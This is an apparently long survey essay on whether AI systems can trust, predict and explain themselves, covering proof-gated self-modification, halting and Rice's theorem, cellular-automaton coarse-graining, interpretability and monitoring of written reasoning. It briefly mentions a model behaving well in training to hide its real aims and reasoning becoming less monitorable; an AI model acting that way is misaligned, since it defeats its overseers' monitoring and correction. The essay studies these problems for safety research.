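Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse once it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

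An agent that chooses its entire policy at the start has no reason to modify itself, as long as the world responds only to what it does and not to how it is built. This is easy to prove, but such an agent has already planned every later action, so the proof doesn't address trust without prediction. The more interesting result is about an agent that chooses each action when the time comes, and so knows the rule it will use but not which action it will choose.

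Suppose this agent considers forcing its later self to take some action b. By assumption, this is worth the same as having its later self choose b freely. Choosing b can't be worth more than the best available choice. The agent knows that its later self will pick the action it judges best, and assumes that this action will be worth at least as much as the best available choice, so forcing b gains nothing.

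The argument also requires that the agent's choices don't work against each other. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It knows which attempt it is on, and it receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it presses red both times, so it would gain by rewriting itself to press green.

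The weakest point is the assumption about value. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that this almost violates the principle they set out to respect. The result also allows the agent to change only one of its later responses at a time. They describe their theorems as sketches that are far from giving practical advice.

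### Changes that carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof. A small checking program, called the gate, would check the proof before admitting the change. A person, a language model or a search procedure could write the proof, and nobody would have to trust the author because the gate would reject any bad proof.

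Amin's worked example uses a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level determines how the one below it runs, and a program can change the level above it. The gate requires a proof that a change only extends the language and leaves existing programs working as before. One change makes a number act as a multiplier when a program uses it like a function, so (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, gives 24. The sum (+ 1 2) still gives 3, and the gate accepts the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result. This would change the answers of existing programs, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it.

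This is close to the agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe, but it avoids their obstacle by requiring less. The gate checks each change on arrival against a fixed requirement on programs, so it doesn't rely on a future checker being right. The problem of trusting a future checker returns when the system wants to alter the gate itself. Amin allows this only through the gate one level up, so the standards at each level depend on those above it, much as each theory in the descending series depends on a stronger one. She leaves the general theory of such repeated reflection open. The guarantee also covers only what the requirement specifies, so checking that old programs still work doesn't show that the new ones are harmless.

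### Learned systems

None of these results applies directly to a trained neural network. A language model doesn't wait for a formal proof before acting, update its beliefs by logical induction, or consult a reflective oracle. MIRI writes in its abstract that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends the formal work as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

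Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons why the problems might matter anyway. First, a system that wanted very high confidence in some property of its successor's code would probably use formal logic to verify it. Second, any agent that trusts its later self enough can fall into the procrastination paradox, since this happens even under the probabilistic scheme. The second reason is more relevant to current models. An agent that leaves a safety check to a later version, which leaves it to the next, would make the same mistake without proving anything. Its developers could prevent this with a deadline or a separate check, without new logic.

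Amin's proposal is the closest to being usable with learned systems, because a language model can write the changes and the proofs. It covers the ordinary code around a model better than the model itself. A programmer can state exactly what it means for old programs to keep working, but nobody has specified as exactly what a network's billions of parameters should do. A gate could still check narrower properties of a network if someone can define them.

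Where it has no proof, a learned system would have to trust its successors on the basis of experience, as people trust their future selves. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the theorem limits proof and experience is not proof. But Demski and colleagues expect that an agent cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at no finite time has it seen all the consequences. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his research programme, adds that intelligent agents can break patterns that would otherwise be reliable, and identifies "fundamental unknowns" in how one agent can trust another. Deep Blue's makers had grounds for trust beyond its record because they had written the search that chose its moves, whereas the developers of a trained network have not written the procedure it uses to choose its outputs.

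## The case that partial self-models are enough

Suppose a route planner for delivery vans starts with some route and repeatedly tries to improve it by reordering the stops. Each iteration takes at most 50 steps, and a counter ends the search after at most 200 iterations. The planner can therefore calculate that it will stop within 10,000 steps without predicting which route it will choose.

This limit guarantees an answer within a hundredth of a second on a machine that performs a million steps a second. If the planner deletes closed roads from its map before searching, it can also know that it will never send a van down one. Both facts hold for every map it could receive.

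The limits described so far don't prevent this. A contrarian program reads a prediction about itself and then falsifies it, but the counter stops the planner regardless of what the planner has read. Calculating the counter's limit takes one multiplication, far less work than the search itself. The planner can also check the counter in a new version of itself without trusting that version's proofs.

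Defenders of partial self-models argue that safety requires answers to a limited set of questions about one system, such as whether it stops and whether it stays within its permissions. The impossibility results rule out procedures that answer every question of some kind, or the same question about every system. A partial self-model could be right about everything its task requires, even though no complete self-model is possible.

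Turing's result rules out only a single procedure that can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) overlooks the word "every" when it takes the halting problem to show that digital computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". It adds that they cannot tell in advance whether they will search forever, but the planner can determine that its search will end.

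### Predicting less detail

One way to get reliable answers about a complicated system is to ask about fewer of its features. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining could make computationally irreducible processes predictable. They studied the 256 elementary cellular automata, the family of simple two-colour rules that includes Rule 30 and Rule 110.

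They divided the row of cells into blocks of N cells and used a function P, called a projection, to give each block a single colour. They then looked for a second automaton B that predicts the colours of the blocks. One step of B has to match N steps of the original automaton A, so that

$$P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x))$$

for every starting row x. We must get the same result whether we run A for N steps and then simplify, or simplify first and then run B for one step.

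Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or right one is. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. Under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can appear only beneath five adjacent black cells. Three rows above the original three, there must therefore have been nine black cells, or three black blocks. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which a cell becomes black only if all three cells above it are black.

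This gives a shortcut for telling whether a block in Rule 146 is black after 3,000 steps without running the automaton. The block is black exactly when the 6,003 cells centred above it in the starting row were all black. The shortcut doesn't help with the finer details of the pattern.

The 2006 paper *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* gives a more practical example. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only the number of cars in each pair (zero, one or two). The resulting three-colour automaton shows where traffic jams form and clear without tracking individual cars.

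Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. These included Rule 110, which they counted as irreducible because it is universal, a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. But the predictable description they found for it contains almost no information. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so if a block of five cells is colored black only when it contains that pattern, every block is white after the initial state. They acknowledged that this was trivial.

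Israeli and Goldenfeld got a better result from a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Albert and Culik had left part of the rule table open, so Israeli and Goldenfeld made cells keep their colour in those cases. A four-colour description then captured three kinds of persistent structure in the pattern. This description is easy to predict because it never changes, even though the underlying automaton can carry out any computation.

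The method failed on 16 rules, namely 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white exchanged. This failure is significant because rule 30 is Wolfram's favourite candidate for irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they lacked computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched all blocks of up to seven cells for projections onto two colours. They estimated that trying every projection at the largest size would have taken about $10^{27}$ years, but their program ruled out most of them early and ran on a laptop. It found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules. It is still unknown whether those rules can be simplified at all.

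Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost all automata can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. They base this on numerical experiments and on the fact that a short program can generate the rule table for even very large blocks. They have no proof, and some of the evidence concerns descriptions as uninformative as the one for Rule 110.

A self-model also needs to predict the right features. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which projections work, and the observer chooses among those. For example, a planner that could predict the length of its route but not the streets it would use could keep a van within its fuel range, but could not ensure that the van avoided a school.

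### Rice's theorem and restricted designs

Engineers can also design a system so that the answer to a safety question follows from how they built it. This is a response to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how the code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

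Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever issues a forbidden command. Let U be a program that issues one, and let M be any program with an input i. We can write a new program that runs M on i, ignores the result and then runs U. If M stops, the new program issues the forbidden command. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches U and issues no commands. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether M stops on i, which would solve the halting problem.

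The proof requires that M can be any program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should instead restrict what they build, starting from a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and developers can build an unlimited number of them.

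For example, a checker can certify that the route planner stops, and calculate the planner's time limit, by looking at how the planner's parts fit together. A single instruction stops. Two pieces of code that stop will still stop if one runs after the other, and a piece that stops will still stop if it is repeated a fixed number of times. The checker adds the limits of pieces that run in sequence and multiplies the limit of a repeated piece by the number of repetitions. It will fail to certify many programs that do stop, so it doesn't contradict Rice's theorem.

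Ordinary neural networks belong to a class of this kind, because they perform a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. If a network's input has L bits, someone could in principle settle any question about its outputs by testing all $2^L$ inputs. For an input of only 100 bits, about six tokens, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests a second. Melo and colleagues accept that a decidable question may require far too much computation to answer in practice, and that a system that always stops may still do harm.

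They also claim that if a system is guaranteed to stop, its other non-trivial properties are decidable. This is true only if the size of the input is limited. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and issue a forbidden command only if M has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it is safe for every n only if M never stops. Deciding whether such programs are safe would therefore require deciding whether M ever stops, which no general procedure can do.

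Limiting time, like limiting input, makes some unanswerable questions answerable, though slowly. *Free Agency and Determinism* gives Lloyd's deciders as an example. No program can predict the decisions of all deciders, but a program with enough time can predict the decisions of all deciders that have a deadline.

Checking each output as it appears takes less work than testing every input beforehand. Melo and colleagues describe a judge, a program that examines a network's output and replaces it with an approved standard output if it rejects it. As long as the network and the judge both finish running, the system never releases anything the judge rejects. A self-model can include this guarantee without describing how the network works.

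Someone still has to write the judge, and Melo and colleagues call this the main practical difficulty. If developers train a network as the judge, the guarantee covers only what that network rejects, and it may not reject everything harmful. A judge that examines one output at a time may also approve many small payments that together empty a bank account.

A language model can be made to stop after a fixed number of tokens, but an agent that keeps calling the model might run forever. A counter that limits the number of calls ensures that the agent stops too. Melo and colleagues also suggest subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows until it exceeds anything the agent could gain by continuing. This seems weaker than a counter because it works only if the agent pursues the reward its designers wrote down.

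### Answering "unknown"

A self-model doesn't have to answer every question. If it can return "unknown" and every yes or no it returns is correct, it is sound but incomplete.

Suppose the planner has stored the fact that its route will use at most 60 sections of road, none longer than 10 kilometres. If someone asks before it starts searching whether the route will be shorter than 700 kilometres, it can answer yes, because no route can exceed 600. If someone asks about 500 kilometres instead, it has to answer "unknown". With a little more computation, it could add up the 60 longest sections on today's map. If they came to 480 kilometres, it could answer yes to that question without having chosen a route.

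More work can resolve some unknowns, but Rice's theorem implies that a sound checker that always responds must still return "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of their correct answers to the checker would give a procedure that decides the property for every program, which the theorem rules out.

It is also easier to confirm that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. If a program issues a forbidden command on some input, a checker that runs it on more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually see it. But if the checker has seen nothing wrong so far, the program may still misbehave later. To confirm that the program is safe, the checker usually has to reason about the code, as the planner does when it relies on its counter.

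Answering "unknown" helps only if the system has something safe to do next. The planner could pass a difficult request to a human dispatcher, but a self-driving car at motorway speed may have no harmless default. Too many unknowns would also make a system useless. The planner's answers about distance are sound because they follow from limits on the map, but learned systems often use a confidence score to decide when to abstain, and they can be confident and wrong.

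### A self-model learned from experience

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent that learns a model of itself from experience, an approach Hibbard first proposed in 2014. He wanted an agent with limited computing power to be able to judge whether getting more would be worthwhile. If it planned ahead in the usual way, it would have to work out what it would decide with the extra power, which would require having that power already.

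Hibbard's agent looks back over its history instead. For each past action, it calculates how good the events that followed were, giving less weight to later ones. It then fits a statistical model that predicts this value, r, from the action. The expected value of a possible next action a is

$$v(a) = \sum_r r \, P(r \mid a, \text{history}),$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest expected value. Suppose adding memory leads to a value of 8 with probability 0.7 and a value of 3 with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 6.5, so the agent would add memory if carrying on unchanged was worth only 6.

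This self-model predicts how well things will go after an action without having to reproduce the agent's future reasoning. Hibbard compares it to predicting a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches. The relationship is regular enough to estimate how strong an improved program will be before anyone builds it.

Hibbard argues that the self-model is not circular, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only an approximate model of itself. This avoids the regress argument. His agent can also choose an action at random to prevent others from predicting what it will do. Its self-model treats "choose at random" as a single option and learns its average value, without predicting which action will result.

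The agent needs relevant experience to learn from. Hibbard suggests that its designers first make it try out improvements to itself and expose it to damage, so that it can learn the effects of both. It would choose its own actions only after this training.

He cannot prove that the agent will stick to its designers' intentions as it changes. He has such a proof for an idealised agent that maximises expected utility exactly, but a real agent can only approximate this. He claims only that the learned model is "probably approximately accurate". He recommends estimating the probability of failure and reducing it, instead of looking for a proof. He adds that formal proofs would not give certainty either, because an agent's assumptions about the world are only probable. This is a good reason to doubt proofs about an agent's effects on people, but it matters less for the planner's step limit, which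 depends only on its code and on the hardware working properly.

### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem appears to show that a system needs a model to control anything. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator here is anything that responds to a system's state to keep some outcome steady, and a good one makes the outcome vary as little as possible.

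Suppose a room is at 10 degrees in cold weather and 20 in warm weather, and turning on the heater adds 10 degrees. The best regulator turns the heater on exactly when the weather is cold, which keeps the room at 20 degrees. Its action depends on the weather according to a fixed rule, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

In the proof, a regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state of the system, and these lead to different outcomes. If it always took the action leading to the outcome that was already more common overall, the outcome would vary less. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator takes only one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state.

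This does not show that the regulator contains a representation it could use to make predictions. A switch wired to a thermometer would satisfy the theorem. So would a heater that is always on, if the room stays at 20 degrees in any weather while the heater is on. The heater's action is still a function of the weather, but a constant one, so it carries no information about the weather.

The theorem also concerns a model of the system being controlled, not of the regulator itself. It applies to self-models only when a system regulates some part of itself, such as its own use of memory. Even then, it gives some support to the view that partial models are enough. The regulator has to distinguish two states only if they require different actions, so a regulator with two possible actions never needs to sort the states into more than two groups.

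### Objections

A partial self-model can be right about every question its designers thought of and still miss the most important one because they didn't think of it. The planner's guarantees about stopping and closed roads wouldn't prevent it from sending fifty lorries an hour past a school. Melo and colleagues use the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water but doesn't know how to make it stop. A time limit would have prevented the flood, but only if the apprentice had thought of it beforehand.

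Defenders can reply that some questions are useful to ask about almost any system. Limits on running time, spending and access to other computers prevent many kinds of harm that nobody has foreseen. They don't prevent harm that a system can do within those limits, which may be harder to anticipate as systems become more capable. Hibbard contrasts the self-driving cars of his time with an imagined system that models the relationships of billions of people. Engineers could specify how the cars should respond to cyclists and pedestrians because the cars' model of the world was simpler than the engineers' own. They could not write safeguards that detailed for the imagined system, because they could not understand its model.

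Restricted designs may also exclude the most capable systems. How much capability they lose depends on the property developers want to guarantee. Programs whose loops all have a limit fixed before they start cannot compute everything that programs in general can, but this hardly matters in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit on the order of $2^{80}$ steps, which few useful computations would ever reach. Guaranteeing harmless behaviour is much harder. Melo and colleagues leave the application of their composition method to language models for future work, and they describe their paper as a restatement of established theorems with no empirical contribution. Hibbard notes that AI made its recent progress by moving from logic to statistical learning, and he thinks systems that require logical certainty are too inefficient to be intelligent.

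Putting a judge around a capable network avoids some of this drawback, because the network can have any design, as long as it halts. The judge then becomes the difficult part, since it may need a lot of knowledge about the world to recognise a harmful output. If so, it will probably have to be a learned system too.

Learned self-models can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the planner has learned from thousands of ordinary days that it usually finishes within 3,000 steps. On the day of a flood, with hundreds of roads closed, it may need all 10,000, so the learned estimate would be badly wrong, but the limit from the counter would still hold. An engineer could use the estimate to schedule other work and rely on the counter for safety.

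For many questions about learned systems, no such limit is available. Hibbard's agent, for instance, can only use past experience to predict whether a new kind of change to itself would turn out well. It could answer "unknown" when a change is too unfamiliar, but it would need a reliable way to recognise such changes, and a test learned from familiar cases might fail on unfamiliar ones. Estimating the probability of failure, as Hibbard recommends, is also difficult in new situations, especially if training or an opponent selects for the cases that the self-model gets wrong.

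## Whether optimisation must outrun explanation

The route planner's guarantees follow from code an engineer wrote, but similar guarantees about a trained network would require someone to work out what training produced. Yampolskiy doubts that people can do this for the most capable systems, and Wolfram has since given probably the best argument for that view. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, bases its research on the hypothesis that a network's behaviour always has an explanation, though perhaps not one people can read.

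### Wolfram's rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram builds learning systems so small that he can draw every step of their computation. Most of them are rule arrays, which are cellular automata in which each cell follows one of two rules at each step. The choices of rule correspond to a network's parameters. To train an array, Wolfram changes one choice at random, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats.

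In one experiment, the two rules are Rule 4 and Rule 146, and the goal is a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A person can easily find a solution that is also easy to understand. Under Rule 4, a black cell between two white ones stays black and no white cell turns black, so a lone black cell lasts forever. Under Rule 146, a lone black cell turns white. The array therefore meets the goal if it uses Rule 146 once, at the black cell's position on the right step, and Rule 4 everywhere else.

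Random changes also reach the goal but usually miss this solution. Most of the arrays they produce make a complicated pattern that happens to end at the right step, and each run gives a different pattern. Wolfram got similar results when he trained arrays to compute a numerical function, with the position of a black cell representing a number. After 50,000 changes, an array came close to the function he wanted, but he could not identify any mechanism in it.

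He concludes that training searches through the many complicated things that simple programs do and keeps whatever gives the right results, rather than building mechanisms. He compares this to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones were available.

Wolfram infers a trade-off. We can know in advance what a system will do only if it is computationally reducible, but a system that makes full use of computation will be capable of irreducible behaviour. He therefore thinks that machine learning would probably lose its successes if we required the results to be understandable. As a small example, he writes the logical function behind Rule 30 as a formula and turns the formula into an array that is fairly easy to follow but considerably larger than those found through random changes.

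This evidence supports a tendency better than it supports a law. Wolfram judges the arrays to be irreducible mainly because their patterns look complicated, and nobody has proved irreducibility even for Rule 30. During training he scored arrays only on their results, so a simple array had no advantage over a complicated one. He reports one exception, in which he started from a uniform array, made the best available change at each step instead of a random one, and reached what he calls a "mechanical" solution to a lifetime problem. The same method got stuck on the numerical function. Whether he could understand the result therefore depended on the task and on how he searched.

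Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that people can describe without following every step. For example, the overall behaviour of a gas is simple, even though nobody can track its molecules. He expects trained networks to have such regularities, but he is unsure whether we will learn anything we want to know from them.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

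Even if a network contains a mechanism that people could understand, finding it may take too long. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that performs a particular job. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how much computation this search requires in multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Language models contain such networks.

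A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it and comparing the outputs, but an efficient method for always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. A network with 1,000 neurons has $2^{1000}$ possible circuits, too many to check one by one. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

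The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit can be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour on the test data but fails on other inputs.

An easier task is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it needs. We can list the neurons and remove them in order until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the next neuron on the list is one that it needs. Binary search can find such a point in a network of 1,000 neurons with about ten tests, provided that the output changes once all the neurons are gone. The circuit may still include hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also aims for automated circuit discovery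 with provable guarantees.

The hardness results are worst-case, so they rule out only a method that is efficient for every network, assuming the usual beliefs about NP-complete problems. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The results also concern the smallest circuits, and an explanation can be useful without being the shortest one.

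### Reasoning without proof

The Alignment Research Center looks for a different kind of explanation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) begins with how mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x + 2$ is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about $1/(\ln N)^2$, so there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes that differ by 2 up to $N$. This estimate grows without limit as $N$ increases, which is a good reason to believe there are infinitely many such pairs, although nobody has proved it.

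The presumption of independence is the rule that, if we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we should estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Further information can overturn such an estimate. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until we notice that one of the two numbers is always even. On this approach, we explain a surprising fact by identifying the relationship that the default estimate left out.

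Christiano and two colleagues want to build a heuristic estimator, a program that receives a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no estimate until it receives a complete proof. For a network, the quantity might be the probability of some disastrous output. Random testing would take about $2^{256}$ tests to tell a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$, but an argument about the network's structure might distinguish them quickly. In 2022, they knew of no estimator that met all six conditions they thought a reasonable one should meet. One of these is that repeating an argument should not change the estimate.

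They concede that a diagonal argument rules out a complete estimator, one that accepts every true statement when given the right argument. Consider a statement equivalent to "no argument will make this estimator accept this statement". If some argument did, the estimator would have accepted a falsehood, and if none does, the statement is true but the estimator never accepts it. They think this does not rule out a sound estimator. However, valid arguments can still push an estimate in the wrong direction, and someone who deliberately selects misleading ones will usually succeed.

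### Why surprising structure should have a reason

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about circuits (networks of logic gates, not sets of neurons).

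The conjecture concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly $e^{-1024}$, or one in $10^{445}$. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has this property, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

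According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a hint. It accepts every circuit with the property when given some reasonably short hint, but rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the hint. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. In this setting, NP = coNP would mean that every circuit with the property has a short proof of it. In the weaker version, the hint only has to be a short reason to think the property plausible.

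The choice of coincidence matters because some coincidences can be checked without an explanation. In an earlier version, the property was that the circuit always outputs 1, which a checker could verify well enough by trying a few random inputs. When n is large, outputs that end in n zeros are so rare that random trials would not reveal whether a circuit ever produces one.

The Alignment Research Center applies the same intuition to trained networks. A model such as GPT-4 makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network would. This is too unlikely to be luck, so something about the model's structure should account for it. The group says it might lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense if the conjecture proved false.

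Wolfram says that his arrays just happen to work. This may well be a coincidence of the kind we should expect when we examine enough possibilities, so the arrays need not be a counterexample to the principle. Jacob Hilton, defending the principle in an online discussion, imagines possibilities that take ten bits to specify and each have a 1 per cent chance of being realised. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur for no particular reason. Similarly, a logical function of three inputs has a table with only eight entries, but some of these functions seem to need an array with 15 two-way choices. Since the array has more choices than the task has requirements, a search can succeed by luck.

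A rough calculation suggests that large language models are different. The 140-gigabyte model considered earlier takes up about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Suppose it trains on ten trillion tokens and predicts them well enough to save ten bits per token, compared with treating every token as equally likely. The total saving is $10^{14}$ bits, about 90 times the size of the model. A predictor that assigned its probabilities at random would have at most a $2^{-k}$ chance of saving k bits. Even a search through every possible parameter setting would therefore be very unlikely to find such a model by luck.

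This shows that the performance as a whole has a reason, but not that every ability has one. Much of the saving could come from simple facts, such as that some words are more common than others. The calculation also doesn't show that people could understand the reason.

The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that a program can use, whether or not people can follow them, because it does not think it safe to assume that people will understand the structures that matter for safety. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a circuit that accepts an input either because b is larger than both a and c, or because a equals c. An estimator given arguments about the circuit's structure might be able to tell which reason applied to a given input. In the same way, a monitor could raise an alarm when a network reached an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason, even if nobody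 understood the reason. Wolfram and the Alignment Research Center could therefore both be right. A network might have no explanation that a person could follow, but still have one that a machine could use to predict its failures.

### From random networks to trained ones

This programme's newest results concern untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random parameters without running it on any sample inputs. The method, cumulant propagation, works layer by layer, calculating a few numbers that summarise the values in each layer, such as their average, spread and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more efficient than running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

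Training makes the problem harder because it creates relationships between neurons that such estimates overlook and that may be impossible to recover from the finished network. The Alignment Research Center essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated, so that someone examining it can't efficiently learn anything about the original algorithm except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's parameters hid its workings this well, an explanation might exist that nobody could find.

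The group's answer is to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it appears. Training finds the structure in small steps, using a feasible amount of computation, so an observer who follows those steps should not have to work out the whole structure at once. The group therefore hopes that the reason for a network's behaviour not only exists but can be found.

But a record of the steps is not yet an explanation, because training makes each change to reduce the error on some batch of examples, which doesn't reveal what the changed parameters now do. The essay says that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Nobody has managed to state the idea of detecting unusual reasons as a precise conjecture, and the group has mostly set it aside for now.

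### A learned algorithm recovered in full

In at least one case, researchers have worked out the whole algorithm that a network learned. In 2023 Neel Nanda and four colleagues studied a small network, of the same general type as a language model, that they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network first memorised its training examples, and only much later began to answer correctly on pairs it had not been trained on.

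They found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it combines their angles using standard identities from trigonometry. It then scores every possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

for a few whole numbers k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest score. To test this account, the researchers removed parts of the computation and checked that the network's performance changed as the account predicted.

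Training produced this method without anyone programming it in, so optimisation can produce a mechanism that people understand. The training also penalised large parameters, which seems to have favoured the general method over memorisation. But the network had only one layer and 12,769 possible questions, and mathematicians already knew the trigonometry involved. For a network that writes legal arguments, researchers may have no such theory to look for.

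### How far explanation reaches in large models

Later methods apply to much larger networks but explain them less completely. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could use sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. People can label many of these features, such as one that responds to mentions of a particular city. They also describe several failures of the method: some features never become active, some duplicate others, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point can produce a different set.

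A list of features also doesn't show what algorithm a model uses, and Anthropic's tracing of how features interact is still incomplete. Nobody has reverse-engineered a frontier language model the way Nanda and his colleagues reverse-engineered a network trained on modular addition. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can handle the most serious failures, such as a model that behaves well during training to hide its real aims.

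They also describe ways of training networks to be easier to interpret. One is to keep most of the connections between neurons at zero, so that each neuron affects only a few others. Such methods directly test Wolfram's trade-off, because if it holds, they should make networks less capable.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of another model. The text's monitorability is how well a reader can use it to tell what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable. A company has little reason to invent this admission, so it is good evidence that people's understanding of models can get worse as the models become more capable.

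It is weaker evidence that this has to happen. Monitorability could fall because a more capable model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would be hard to prevent without giving up some capability. It could also fall because something in training changed how the model writes, which developers might be able to undo. Written reasoning is only text that the model produces, so it could become less informative even while tools for studying the model's internal computation improved. Those tools have improved a great deal since 2023, but according to Barez and colleagues they have still lagged behind the models' capabilities. Wolfram would expect a widening gap, but we would also expect one if developers had put far more effort into capability than into legibility.

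A better test would be to train pairs of networks with the same data and computing power, requiring only one network in each pair to be easy to interpret. If the interpretable networks fell further behind as the networks grew, whatever method researchers used to make them interpretable, this would be strong evidence for Wolfram's trade-off. If they kept up, his claim would be wrong for the tasks tested. The Alignment Research Center's programme would face a serious problem if someone found a family of circuits with an extremely unlikely property and good grounds for thinking that no short explanation of it exists. The programme would gain much more support if an estimator predicted how often a large trained network makes some rare error before anyone had seen the error, and extensive testing then confirmed the figure.

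## What language models can report about themselves

Nobody can yet use a large model's parameters to work out everything it will do, so it would be convenient to ask the model instead. Models readily answer questions about themselves, but it is hard to tell whether an answer draws on anything inside the model. The answer could instead come from the many texts about language models in its training data, or from the model's earlier output, which users can also see.

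### The outside observer

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. The man can say correctly whether he has a fever, but so can anyone who looks at the thermometer. Similarly, a language model's correct reports about itself show privileged access only if the model does better than an outside observer with the same evidence.

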